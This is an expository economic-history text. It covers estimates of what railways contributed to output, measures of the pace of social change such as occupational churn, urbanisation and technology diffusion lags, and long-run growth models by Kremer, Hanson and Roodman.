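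Growth accounts leave out a technology's effect on later inventions, which is their most important omission for the long-run growth rate. They credit each invention only with its own equipment and cost savings. Computers need electricity, and many early power stations ran on steam, but the accounts attribute the whole gain from computers to computers. If electricity deserved even a tenth of the credit for that gain, it would still have been adding about 0.15 percentage points a year to American growth in the late 1990s, seventy years after its surge in the factories. No one has found a convincing way to estimate the right fraction.

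## What railways contributed to output

Most historians of railways have used counterfactuals instead of growth accounting, asking how much a country would have lost if it had moved its goods by canal and wagon. Their estimates for the United States in 1890 range from about 3% to 27% of national output. Most of the difference comes from their assumptions about the rest of the economy.

### The social saving

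The traditional measure is the social saving, the extra cost of doing a year's work without the technology in question. For railway freight, Crafts gives the formula as

social saving = (price by water − price by rail) × quantity carried by rail.

If canals charge £2 to move a ton, railways charge £1, and the railways carry 100 tons a year, the social saving is £100.

The economic historian Gary Hawke put the social saving of railways in England and Wales in 1850 at £9.7 million. British output that year was £523 million, so the saving was

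9.7 / 523 ≈ 0.019,

or about 1.9% of output. This is slightly too low, because the output figure covers a larger area than the railways. If England and Wales produced 79% of the total, which was their share of UK output in 1871, the saving was about 2.3% of their own output.

The social saving usually overstates the benefit, because it assumes that people would have shipped just as much at the higher price. Suppose that in the example above, customers would have sent only 50 tons by canal. They save £1 a ton on those. They ship the other 50 tons only because rail is cheaper, and moving them is worth between £1 and £2 a ton to the customer. If the amount shipped always halves when the price doubles, the true gain is about £69, not £100. The overstatement is greater when the price falls further. Assuming demand responds in the same way, Leunig (2010), in *Social Savings*, calculates that the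 true gain is 40% of the social saving when the price falls to a fifth of its earlier level, and 26% when it falls to a tenth.

The social saving estimate can also be too low, because the formula assumes that canals could have carried all the extra traffic at their old prices. If the canals had become congested, doing without railways would have cost more.

### Were railways indispensable?

The economist Walt Rostow called railways "decisive" in starting self-sustained growth in the United States. Robert Fogel developed the social saving in the 1960s to test such claims. He argued that heavy use doesn't prove a large benefit. If railways had been identical to canals but very slightly cheaper, they would have taken all the traffic and left the country hardly any richer.

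Fogel estimated an upper bound on the railways' contribution, because if even an exaggerated estimate was small, railways could not have been indispensable. He calculated how much more it would have cost to move the freight of 1890 by existing waterways and by wagon than by rail. This difference, called the social saving, was at most 4.7% of national output for all freight. Spread over the sixty years from 1830 to 1890, a gain of that size adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth.

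Fogel also made a lower estimate for farm goods moving within regions, assuming that people would have adapted to a country without railways. He left out land that would not have been worth farming, assumed better roads, and added 37 canals that he planned from detailed maps of the terrain. With these adjustments, the saving from railways on those goods could be as low as 0.8% of national output.

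The 4.7% figure depends heavily on waterways being available as an alternative to rail. If wagons had been the only alternative, Fogel's estimate would have been more than a third of national income. Even with canals available, 85% of the saving on farm goods moving within regions came from replacing wagons. Main lines carried heavy traffic but contributed little of the benefit, because they often followed routes that already had good canals.

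Other researchers made different assumptions and got larger figures. Albert Fishlow's estimate for the United States in 1890 was about twice Fogel's. Estimates for Mexico and Brazil around 1910 are higher, at about 20% to 40% of national income, probably because neither country had many canals. Leunig warns against close comparisons between countries because the studies used different methods and dates. Estimates for China and Russia are low even though both countries also industrialised late, so a lack of earlier development doesn't guarantee a large saving.

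### Passengers' time

Hawke's estimates left out the time passengers saved. Hawke reasoned that most workers could not choose their hours, so they could not turn a faster journey into extra pay. Leunig (2006), in *Time is Money*, counted the time anyway, because people value leisure. Leunig valued the time saved at the full wage for business travel and for people who would otherwise have walked, and at half the wage for other journeys.

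Leunig also corrected the savings on fares. Hawke had assumed that first-class passengers would otherwise have hired private carriages at two shillings per person per mile. But two shillings was the price of the whole carriage, which could carry three or four people, so Leunig used ten pence (a shilling was twelve pence). Third-class passengers would mostly have walked. In 1865, they paid £4.6 million in fares they would not have paid on foot, but saved 391 million hours, worth £10.6 million.

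With these changes, the social saving of passenger railways in England and Wales was about 2% of output in 1850, 5% in 1865 and 14% in 1912. By 1912, passengers were saving five billion hours a year, roughly the working time of 1.8 million people. Time savings accounted for 10 of the 14 percentage points and cheaper fares for the other 4. The 1912 figure is less certain, because by then some third-class passengers could have afforded a coach or a bicycle.

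Passengers' gain from railways is smaller after allowing for journeys that people made only because trains were fast and cheap. Leunig puts this smaller gain at 2.9% of output in 1865 and about 6% in 1912, so it grew by about 0.08% of output a year between 1830 and 1865 and by 0.07% a year after that. It kept growing for eighty years, long after railways had stopped adding much to measured growth, but its growth did not speed up.

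Leunig credits passenger railways with about a sixth of British productivity growth between 1830 and 1865, if productivity includes the value of saved time. That share is an upper estimate, because it uses the full social saving. Much of the benefit was leisure, which national output doesn't include.

### Comparing places by their access to markets

The social saving counts only the benefits to people who ship goods or travel. Paul David objected in 1969 that cheap transport also lets firms in other industries cut their costs by producing on a larger scale. He suggested that the total benefit could be ten times the social saving, but Leunig points out that David named no industry in which larger scale had cut costs in this way.

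More recent studies look for wider effects by comparing places. Simply comparing counties with and without a railway would be misleading, because companies built lines where they expected growth, and a new line also affects places far from its route. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, therefore measured each US county's market access, which depends on the whole transport network. In the simplified form given by Hornbeck (2025), in *Amplified Gains from Transportation*, the market access of county c is

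MA_c = Σ τ_cd^(−θ) × L_d.

The sum covers every other county d, where L_d is that county's population, τ_cd is the cost of trading with it, and θ describes how sharply trade falls as the cost rises. If θ were 3, cutting τ by a fifth would nearly double the weight of that county's population. A railway between two distant cities can therefore improve market access in a county that has no line of its own.

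Donaldson and Hornbeck used farmland values to measure the benefit of railways, since land can't move and its price should rise when farmers can reach better markets. They recalculated market access in 1890 with only waterways and wagons. They estimated that removing all railways would have reduced total farmland value by 60%, and that extra canals or better roads would have prevented little of the loss.

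*Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) reports that this loss equaled 3.2% of national output a year. The percentage is so much smaller because income from farmland was only about 5% of national output, as the two figures imply. The result is close to the 2.7% that the paper quotes from Fogel, much of which also reflects lost land value.

### Why Hornbeck and Rotemberg's estimate is so much larger

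Hornbeck and Rotemberg applied the same measure to manufacturing, using census data by county and industry for 1860, 1870 and 1880. To avoid crediting railways with growth that had attracted the railways in the first place, they controlled for local railway construction and relied on changes elsewhere in the network. They also used the fact that counties on navigable water had less to gain from railways.

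A county's productivity here means the value of its output minus the cost of its inputs. A one-standard-deviation larger increase in a county's market access raised its productivity by 20%. Nearly all of this gain came from factories using more labour, materials and capital, with little change in how much they produced from the same inputs.

In a perfectly efficient economy, using more inputs would not raise productivity in this sense, because firms would already have expanded until hiring another worker added only as much value as it cost. But the average county's factories spent only about 80 cents on inputs for every dollar of revenue. Hornbeck and Rotemberg attribute the difference to high profit margins, limits on borrowing and other market failures, and conclude that factories were inefficiently small. If better transport led these factories to increase sales by $100, they would use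 $80 more in inputs and the country would gain $20.

Productivity gains also depend on which factories expand. Chicago Booth's *Where Does New Technology Have the Biggest Impact?* gives the example of linen, where extra sales at a 10% profit margin raise productivity more than extra sales at a 5% margin.

Fogel's method leaves out this gain because it assumes that inputs are worth exactly what they cost. Their model also reverses the effect of demand. In an efficient economy, the social saving overstates the gain if cheap transport causes a lot of extra activity. If that activity produces more than it costs, the extra output adds to the gain, and the social saving is no longer an upper bound.

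Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that without railways, US productivity in 1890 would have been lower by 26.7% of national output. Fogel's extra canals would have reduced the loss only to 23.5%. Most of the loss follows from multiplying three averages:

0.132 × 1.11 × 1.6 ≈ 0.234.

The first number is the average gap between what inputs produced and what they cost, as a share of revenue. The second is how much inputs would have fallen without railways, in logarithms, which is equivalent to a fall of about two-thirds. The third is the ratio of total sales to national output. A logarithmic fall of 0.234 is about 21%. The rest of the loss arises because activity would have shifted towards counties with smaller gaps.

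Inputs fall so far because, in the model, people leave or never arrive until the remaining workers are as well off as they were with railways. Under this assumption, the 1890 population would have been 66% smaller without railways. The table shows how the results change with other assumptions.

| US population in 1890 without railways | Loss of productivity | Loss of workers' welfare |
|---|---|---|
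| 66% lower | 26.7% | none |
| 51% lower | 20% | 13% |
| 33% lower | 14% | 22% |
| Unchanged | 5.5% | 32.7% |

The 33% corresponds to a country without its foreign-born residents and the white children of foreign-born parents. Hornbeck and Rotemberg think the truth probably lies between the first and last rows. In the first row, the United States is much smaller but its workers are no poorer, so the 26.7% is a poor guide to income per person. In the last row, productivity falls much less but workers lose almost a third of their welfare. Even then, adding Fogel's 2.7% for direct transport costs brings the total to 8.2%, about three times his estimate.

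The estimate also assumes that farming had the same gaps as manufacturing. If farms had no such gaps, the loss would be 16.5%. If the census missed some of the factories' costs, the measured gaps would be too large. Ignoring the gap for capital, the hardest input to measure, reduces the loss to 20.2%. The published 99% confidence interval is narrow, from about 25% to 27%, because it covers sampling error in the measured gaps but none of these assumptions. The evidence that railways had effects beyond those Fogel counted is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of their size.

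### Growth near stations in England and Wales

Bogart, You and colleagues (2022), in *Railways, divergence, and structural change in 19th century England and Wales*, compared 9,489 parishes and similarly small places. Railway companies wanted to serve places that were likely to grow, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect of a station. Bogart and colleagues therefore worked out the cheapest routes between large towns, given the terrain, and used them to predict which places would get a station only because they lay on the way. They left out places close to the towns.

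Having a railway station by 1851 added 0.87 percentage points a year to a place's population growth over the next forty years, enough to make its population about 41% larger in 1891 than it would otherwise have been. A station also reduced the share of men working in agriculture by 12 percentage points by 1881. The effect on population was close to zero in the 60% of places that were least densely populated in 1801.

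Some of the growth near stations was drawn from places slightly farther away. Compared with places more than 20 km from a station, places less than 3 km away grew faster and places 3 to 15 km away grew more slowly. A comparison between places can therefore count moved activity as new activity. Suppose two villages of equal size would each have grown by 10%, but one gets a station and draws people from the other, so that it grows by 15% and the other by 5%. Comparing the two shows an effect of 10 percentage points, although their total growth is unchanged.

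Bogart and colleagues also estimated that if no place had had a station by 1851, the largest 5% of places would have held 62.4% of the population in 1891 instead of 67.6%. This estimate takes the national population as given, so it shows how railways affected urbanisation but not whether they increased total output.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg use a model of trade between all US counties to try to account for activity that railways only moved from one county to another. The model can separate national gains from local ones, but it relies on assumptions about migration that comparisons between counties can't test.

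### From lost output to growth

All the estimates of lost output describe a level effect, because they compare output at a given date with and without railways. Hornbeck and Rotemberg calculate that a loss of 26.7% equals about 12 years of productivity growth at the manufacturing rate. If everything else had improved at the same pace, an economy without railways would have reached the actual 1890 level of productivity around 1902.

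They also estimated how much lower productivity would have been in 1890 if railway building had stopped at earlier dates. The results suggest that the gains from expansion were running out.

| Last year of railway building | Loss of productivity in 1890 | Gain from the next decade's lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 22.3% | 6.7 points |
| 1860 | 15.6% | 5.7 points |
| 1870 | 9.9% | 7.3 points |
| 1880 | 2.6% | 2.6 points |

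The lines built in the 1880s added about a third as much to output as those built in the 1870s, as one would expect of a network nearing completion. But the figures measure what each line contributed to the economy of 1890, so they don't show how much it added to growth when it opened.

Railways could still have raised the growth rate through invention, for example by enlarging markets and so making new machines more profitable to develop. Hornbeck and Rotemberg leave this out by holding each county's technical efficiency fixed when they model the economy without railways. They cite research by Elisabeth Perlman that links railways to more patenting, but part of the increase came from lower-quality patents.

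## Measures of the pace of social change

National output can grow steadily while people's lives change quickly, or the other way round. Moving from a farm to a city or getting running water greatly changes how a family lives, whatever the country's growth rate. Researchers have therefore looked for other measures of pace, such as how fast workers change occupations, how soon new technologies arrive and how hurried people feel.

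Many of these measures are shares of a population, which can't rise above 100% or fall below zero. The spread of a new technology or way of life often follows an S-shaped logistic curve, in which

yearly change in share = s × share × (1 − share),

where s is a fixed speed. If s is 3% a year, the share grows by 0.27 percentage points a year when it stands at 10%, by 0.75 points at 50%, and by 0.27 points again at 90%. Change seems to speed up and then slow down, though s stays the same throughout. One way to allow for this is to use the odds, which are the share divided by the remainder. On a logistic curve the odds change by a constant percentage each year, so a shift in that percentage is better evidence that the pace itself has changed.

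### Leaving the farm

About 78% of men in England and Wales worked in farming in 1381, according to *How important was agriculture before and during the Industrial Revolution?* (Shaw-Taylor, 2024). The table shows how this share declined from then on, with the pace calculated both ways. The odds here are the number of men in farming for each man outside it.

| Period | Share of men in farming | Fall in the share per decade | Fall in the odds per decade |
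|---|---|---|---|
| 1381–1601 | 78% to 64% | 0.6 points | 3% |
| 1601–1701 | 64% to 47% | 1.7 points | 7% |
| 1701–1761 | 47% to 43% | 0.7 points | 3% |
| 1761–1817 | 43% to 42% | 0.2 points | 1% |
| 1817–1851 | 42% to 28% | 4.1 points | 17% |
| 1851–1911 | 28% to 11% | 2.8 points | 17% |

The share of British workers in farming hardly changed during the decades of Watt's engine and the first cotton mills. It then fell much faster than ever before, and the odds that a worker was in farming kept falling at about the same rate until 1911. Factories and railways drew workers off the land, but Britain also began to import much of its food, so technology at home can't explain the whole decline.

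The earlier burst, in the seventeenth century, came before any steam engine. Wallis, Colson and Chilosi (2017), in *Structural change and economic growth in the British economy*, traced it using nearly 415,000 English wills and related records that gave a man's occupation. They estimate that the share of men working in farming fell in England from about 68% around 1600 to 45% by the early eighteenth century, but changed little in Wales.

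Wills are a biased source, because richer men were more likely to leave one. Shaw-Taylor reports that farmers were 20 times as likely as labourers to appear in these records, and corrects for this by comparing the records with baptism registers from the same parishes. Wallis and colleagues checked their results against the occupations of more than 230,000 fathers of London apprentices, which showed a similar decline. Both studies cover only men, so women's work could have changed differently.

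The date of 1600 matches Bouscasse and colleagues' estimate of when British productivity began to grow. Famine records also suggest that farming was becoming more productive. According to Shaw-Taylor, a famine in 1597–98 killed 1–2% of people in England and Wales. Terrible weather in the 1690s led to famines that killed around 10% of people in Scotland and France but apparently nobody in England, even though a much smaller share of men worked in farming there by then.

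The United States also moved out of farming, but later. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, find that farming's share of workers fell from more than 40% in 1880 to about 3% in 1970. The share fell by roughly 4 percentage points a decade throughout, which was about a tenth of its level in 1880 but a quarter of its level in 1940. Fewer than 2% of American workers now farm, so no later technology can repeat this decline.

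### Cities and lifespans

Urbanisation has levelled off in the same way. About 5% of English people lived in towns of more than 5,000 people in 1500, and 28% did in 1800, a rise of less than one percentage point a decade. Census figures, which define towns differently, show the urban share of the population of England and Wales rising from about half in 1851 to more than three-quarters in 1901, or roughly 5 points a decade. The share has risen only slightly since.

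The US census counted 26% of Americans as urban in 1870, 74% in 1970 and 80% in 2020. The urban share grew more slowly after 1970, only partly because it cannot exceed 100%. The ratio of urban to rural residents, which has no such limit, rose by about 23% a decade from 1870 to 1970 and by about 7% a decade from 1970 to 2020.

Life expectancy has no obvious ceiling of this kind. In developed countries it has risen from around 40 years to over 80 since industrialisation began. In a 2002 paper, the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel tracked women's life expectancy in whichever country had the highest figure at the time. It rose in a nearly straight line, by about two and a half years a decade, from 45 years in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan in 2000. This growth was additive, as in Philippon's model of productivity, so the percentage growth rate roughly halved over the period.

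The rise in life expectancy has since slowed. Life expectancy for Japanese women rose by only about 2.5 years between 2000 and 2024. In the United States, life expectancy for both sexes combined rose by about 4 years a decade between 1900 and 1950, 1.7 years a decade between 1950 and 2000, and 1 year a decade between 2000 and 2019. The early gains came largely from saving children, and saving a child adds many more years of life than saving an 80-year-old. Once nearly all children survive, medicine has to improve much more to produce the same gain.

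### Turnover between occupations

New kinds of job can keep replacing old ones, so turnover between occupations could in principle continue at any pace. Deming and colleagues measure it with an index they call churn. They sort American jobs into 20 groups and calculate

churn = sum over all groups of |share at the end of the decade − share at the start|.

Between 2012 and 2022, for example, sales jobs fell from 10.8% to 9.1% of employment, which adds 1.7 points to churn, and business jobs rose from 4.4% to 5.8%, which adds 1.4. Every shift counts twice, as one group's loss and another's gain, so churn of 10 points means at least 5% of jobs moved between groups.

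Occupational churn peaked between 1940 and 1970. Farming's share of jobs fell by more than 13 percentage points in those decades, and transport's share fell from 15% to 8% as cars replaced railways, while office and professional work grew quickly. Churn in 1880–1900 was also higher than in any decade of the computer era, though that figure covers twenty years because data for 1890 are missing. Churn was lowest from 1990 to 2017. *False Alarmism* (2017), published by ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours faster innovation, had already reported that churn was at a historic low, using data going back to 1850.

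The low figures partly reflect the end of the shift out of farming. Farming's decline and the matching gains in other occupations added about 26 points to churn between 1940 and 1970. Only 3% of workers were still on farms in 1970, so this shift could add at most 6 points after that. Other occupations would have had to change much faster than before to keep total churn from falling.

Churn between 2010 and 2019 was among the lowest on record, but when Deming and colleagues extended the period to 2022, churn was the highest since the 1970s. Extending the period to 2024 raised churn slightly further. Jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics grew from 6.5% of employment in 2010 to nearly 10% in 2024, while retail sales jobs fell from 7.5% to 5.7% between 2013 and 2023.

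These newest figures cover 12 and 14 years. At a steady pace of change, a 14-year period would show 40% more churn than a ten-year one. The longer periods can't explain the whole increase, because adding three years turned one of the calmest periods into the most turbulent in decades. But those three years included the pandemic, and Deming and colleagues leave open whether the faster pace will last.

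Churn also does not capture change within each group. A farmer who replaced horses with a tractor and a secretary who replaced a typewriter with a computer both kept the same occupation. The index therefore measures how fast the mix of occupations changes, which can differ considerably from how fast the work itself changes.

### How soon new technologies arrive

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), a study of 15 technologies in 166 countries, found that countries adopted new technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. In a 2008 version, Comin and Hobijn calculated that this lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers.

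Many countries have no record of the year a technology arrived, so Comin and Hobijn inferred it from the shape of the technology's usage curve. Use tends to grow fast just after a technology arrives and more slowly later, so a curve that is still steep suggests a recent arrival. They estimated that steam and motor ships arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. The method gave plausible and precise dates in about two-thirds of cases.

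*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extended the work to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and renewable energy. The table gives some of its estimates. The last column compares how intensively countries use a technology with how intensively advanced economies use it, after allowing for differences in when it arrived.

| Technology | Dated from | Average lag in years | Intensity of use (advanced economies = 100%) |
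|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 117 | 86% |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 | 74% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 76% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

Lags have clearly become shorter, but the table probably exaggerates by how much. Fink and colleagues date electric cars from a prototype but 4G from its commercial launch, which leaves out its years of development. Recent technologies also can't have long lags yet. A country that adopts 4G fifty years after its launch will do so in 2059, so it isn't in the data. Fink and colleagues also report that lags shortened much faster for technologies invented after 1990, but that result is based on three successive generations of mobile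 network.

Much of the shortening in adoption lags also came from developing economies catching up. For each year later that a technology was invented, the lag fell by 1.2% in developing economies and 0.7% in advanced ones. Over a century, these rates amount to a fall of about 70% in developing economies and about half in advanced ones, so lags at the frontier shortened more slowly than the world average suggests.

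A technology's arrival is also only the start of its effect on daily life. A country with a few hundred cars has adopted the car, though most of its people still walk. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri separated when countries adopted technologies from how intensively they used them. They found that rich and poor countries had become more alike in the first but less alike in the second. Fink and colleagues find the same for technologies invented before 1990. In their data, mobile networks show the reverse pattern, but those figures count everyone who lives within range of a network, whether or not they own a phone.

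### Rosa's theory of social acceleration

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa argues that modern societies as a whole are speeding up. In *What Is Social Acceleration?*, he describes three kinds of acceleration. The first is technical acceleration, which makes transport, communication and production faster. The second is the acceleration of social change, which means people change jobs, homes, partners or political parties more often. The third is a faster pace of life, as people fit more activities into each day. LSE's *Book Review* (2013) explains the second kind as a "contraction of the present", in which the past remains a useful guide to the future for ever shorter periods.

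Technical acceleration is the easiest kind to document. The top speed of travel rose from about 15 kilometres an hour to well over 1,000, and crossing the Atlantic now takes hours instead of weeks. Rosa's theory tries to explain why people feel short of free time when faster machines should give them more of it. If people travel twice as fast but go three times as far, they spend 50% more time travelling. Rosa cites an American survey from 1975 in which people with washing machines spent slightly more time at home each day than people without them, and argues that households used the time saved to do more.

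The main difficulty in studying the pace of social change is measuring it. Rosa complains of a "notorious lack of clarity" about acceleration in the social sciences, and proposes defining it as an increase in quantity per unit of time. This definition covers parcels delivered, jobs per working life and activities per day, but doesn't specify how to combine them or which ones to count. It is also easy to meet, because even an economy growing at a steady 2% a year counts as accelerating. Much of the apparent conflict between Rosa and the economists comes from defining acceleration differently.

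The testable parts of the theory have had mixed results. In the Ouishare interview *We have become too fast for nature*, Rosa dates the start of acceleration to the eighteenth century, with surges in the late nineteenth century, the early twentieth century and the 1990s. But the 1990s were among the decades with the least change on record in American occupations. Brad Aeon tested the pace of life directly, using time-use data from more than 236,000 Americans. By 2019, Americans were doing fewer kinds of activity in a day than in 2003, moving between places less and sleeping more. The share who always felt rushed fell from 31% in 2004 to 22% in 2016. Trends elsewhere varied, and in some developed countries more people reported working at high speed.

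Sixteen years of data are too few to settle a claim about three centuries, and nobody surveyed how rushed people felt in 1800. Rosa also points out that time-use surveys handle multitasking badly. Still, if technology steadily raised the pace of life, the data should have shown an increase during the years when smartphones spread.

### The American home since 1870

Robert Gordon's history *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) argues that daily life in the United States changed more between 1870 and 1970 than it has since. In 1870, most families carried water into the house and ashes out of it, lit rooms with candles or oil lamps, and travelled no faster than a horse unless they took a train. By 1970, nearly every home had electric light, running water, a refrigerator and a television, and most families had a car. Kitchens have changed less since then, and someone from 1970 would recognise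 almost everything in a modern one.

Gordon's explanation is that many of these changes could happen only once. Once a home has running water, nobody has to carry water into it, so later improvements can't save that work again. The speed of passenger travel rose from that of a horse to that of a jet airliner by the late 1950s and has hardly increased since.

Household data broadly support this account, though much of the change came late in Gordon's century. Only 3% of American homes had electric lighting in 1899. About 45% still lacked full plumbing in 1940, but only about 7% did by 1970. Homes therefore changed fastest during a period that overlapped with the peak in occupational churn.

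The comparison is less clear for health, because it depends on whether improvement is measured in absolute or percentage terms. About 100 of every 1,000 American babies died before their first birthday in 1915, 20 in 1970 and 5.6 in 2022. That is a drop of 80 deaths per 1,000 births in the first period and about 14 in the second. In percentage terms, the slowdown was modest, with infant mortality falling by 2.9% a year before 1970 and 2.4% a year afterwards.

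Critics also object that Gordon gives too little weight to computers and the internet, which changed how people communicate, shop and entertain themselves. Gordon replies that official statistics also missed much of the benefit of earlier inventions, and probably missed more of it. There is no common unit for comparing the value of a search engine with that of a flush toilet. Gordon's case is strongest for physical work, comfort and survival, and weakest for information and social life.

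### Which kinds of change slowed down

In the frontier economies, the moves out of farming, into cities and into homes with water and power are largely complete. Life expectancy and infant survival are still improving, but by smaller amounts than before. Occupational turnover slowed after 1970 and may recently have picked up. Only the arrival of new technologies has sped up throughout the period. The evidence that these technologies also come into full use sooner is much weaker.

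On most of these measures, change was faster between about 1820 and 1970 than before or since. This looks more like a temporary rise in the pace of change than a continuing acceleration. It also fits a series of large one-time changes, each of which was eventually completed.

However, the choice of measures biases the comparison. A series that goes back to 1870 can only track things that people already counted then, such as farmers, town-dwellers and deaths. Industrialisation had the most time to transform these areas. The share of people who work, shop or meet their partners online was zero in 1970, so a historian who judged the pace of change by those shares would conclude that nearly all of it had happened since 1990.

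## Growth over thousands of years

Whether a study finds a lasting change in the pace of growth can depend as much on the period it covers as on what it measures. US income per person has grown at roughly 2% a year since 1870, but over thousands of years growth has accelerated greatly. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) calculated that world population grew by less than 0.001% a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, 0.04% a year from then until AD 1, and 0.07% a year from AD 1 to 1600. In the 1960s it grew by about 2% a year.

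Studies of such long periods usually measure world population or total world output. In a Malthusian economy, better technology increases the population instead of living standards, so income per person would miss most of the progress. But world totals combine frontier economies with countries that are catching up, so they aren't directly comparable with the American record.

### Kremer's model of population and ideas

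Kremer's model has two main assumptions. The first is that population depends on technology. Output is

Y = A p^α T^(1−α),

where A is technology, p is population and T is land, which is fixed and set at 1. Population grows whenever income per person is above some level ȳ and shrinks whenever it is below. It therefore settles at

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α)).

If land's share of income, 1−α, is a third, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

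The second assumption is that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something that everyone else can then use. Twice as many people have twice as many ideas, so technology grows at the rate g × p, where g measures how inventive each person is. Combining the two assumptions gives

growth rate of p = c × p, where c = g/(1−α).

The growth rate is proportional to the size of the population. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and it is faster than exponential growth. Solving the equation for a starting population p₀ gives

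p(t) = 1 / (1/p₀ − ct).

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(c p₀), when population becomes infinite. Kremer's main estimate of c is 0.52 percentage points of growth per billion people. At that rate, a population of one billion would take about 95 years to double, then 48 to double again, then 24. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 191 years.

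The table compares some of Kremer's data with growth of exactly 0.52 points per billion people.

| Start of period | Population | Actual yearly growth | Growth predicted from population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.005% | 0.002% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 0.85% |
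| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The fit is good for such a simple model, except in the last row. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted a similar curve and predicted, presumably as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

Kremer also compared regions that had lost contact with each other. Rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World around the end of the last ice age. Larger regions could support more people, so they should have developed technology faster. In 1500, the five regions ranked in the same order by technology as by size, which had a 1 in 120 chance of happening at random. The Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.03. Tasmanians lacked even boomerangs and bone needles, and the people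 of Flinders Island had died out.

Five regions are not much evidence, since they also differed in things like land quality. The model's numbers also fit less well than its ordering of the regions. To match the Old World's population in 1500, Kremer needed a value of c about six times the one in the table, and even then the model predicted less than a sixth of the actual population density of the Americas.

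The model can also accelerate if ideas get harder to find, but only up to a point. In Jones's equation, φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If doubling the number of researchers doubles their output of ideas, population growth in Kremer's general model is proportional to

p^(1 − (1−α)(1−φ)).

Growth accelerates if the exponent is above zero. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, φ is 0 and the exponent is about two-thirds. But Jones's modern estimate for φ is about −2, which makes the exponent zero if land's share is a third, and growth would then be exponential. A smaller land share would restore the acceleration, so whether the model predicts acceleration depends on φ and land's share, which nobody has measured for ancient economies.

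### Hanson's sequence of growth eras

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) describes the same history as a few separate eras, each with a constant growth rate. Its data are economist Brad DeLong's estimates of world output, with newer population figures for the period before 10,000 BC.

In this account, a faster way of growing starts as a tiny part of the economy. Suppose a new sector makes up a thousandth of the economy and doubles every 15 years, while the rest hardly grows. After 150 years, the two are about the same size, and from then on the new sector increasingly determines overall growth, which rises sharply although neither part has sped up. Hansen and Prescott's model of industrialisation works in much the same way.

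Hanson combines an old sector x and a new sector y using the formula

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

A high value of *a* makes the changeover abrupt, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. The best fit has a fairly sharp change from hunting to farming and a slow one from farming to industry. The table lists the eras in Hanson's preferred version, with the growth of animal brains for comparison.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed compared with previous era | Doublings during the era |
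|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | | about 16, of brain size |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 150 times | 8.9, of output |
| Farming | 909 years | 250 times | 7.6, of output |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 140 times | at least 9.2, of output |

Hanson projects a further era by assuming that the next speedup will be about as large as an earlier one. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three past speedups gives new doubling times of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The start date is harder to estimate. If each era lasts for a similar number of doublings of total output, the next one should already have begun, in 1976 or 1996. If Hanson counts only the doublings of the dominant sector, the dates are 2067 and 2075, or 2120 using the era of brain growth.

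This projection uses only three past speedups, and one of them involves brain size rather than economic output. World output has also never doubled in the 6.3 years estimated for the present era, which would take growth of 11.6% a year. Output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and he explained the slower growth by placing the economy partway through a long transition that would reach its halfway point in 2020. Growth should therefore have kept rising, but output took about 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

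Hanson's curves fit the data better than a smooth hyperbolic curve, with an average error of under 2% compared with 10%. But they also have more freedom to fit the data, because they have eight adjustable parameters and a simple hyperbolic curve has three.

### Roodman's random version of accelerating growth

A smooth curve has no room for plagues, wars or lucky inventions. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, therefore added randomness to the accelerating model. In simplified form,

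growth rate of Y = sY^B + δ + random shocks,

where Y is world output, s sets the overall speed, and δ allows for things like depreciation. If B is zero, growth is exponential on average. If it is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. A shock also changes what happens next, because an economy that loses a third of its output to a plague then grows more slowly.

Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output therefore raises the main part of the growth rate by nearly half. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a less technical account, describes many simulations of history from the same starting point. Growth took off by 3000 BC in one simulation and still had not taken off by AD 5000 in others. In simulations that started from 2019 output, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047,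 with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063.

That range is much too narrow to use as a forecast, because it accounts for random events and errors in the estimated numbers but not for the possibility that the equation itself is wrong. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. The model leaves out limits on energy and the time people take to adopt inventions. In a version with natural resources that a growing economy uses up, output explodes and then collapses. Roodman takes the date as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest.

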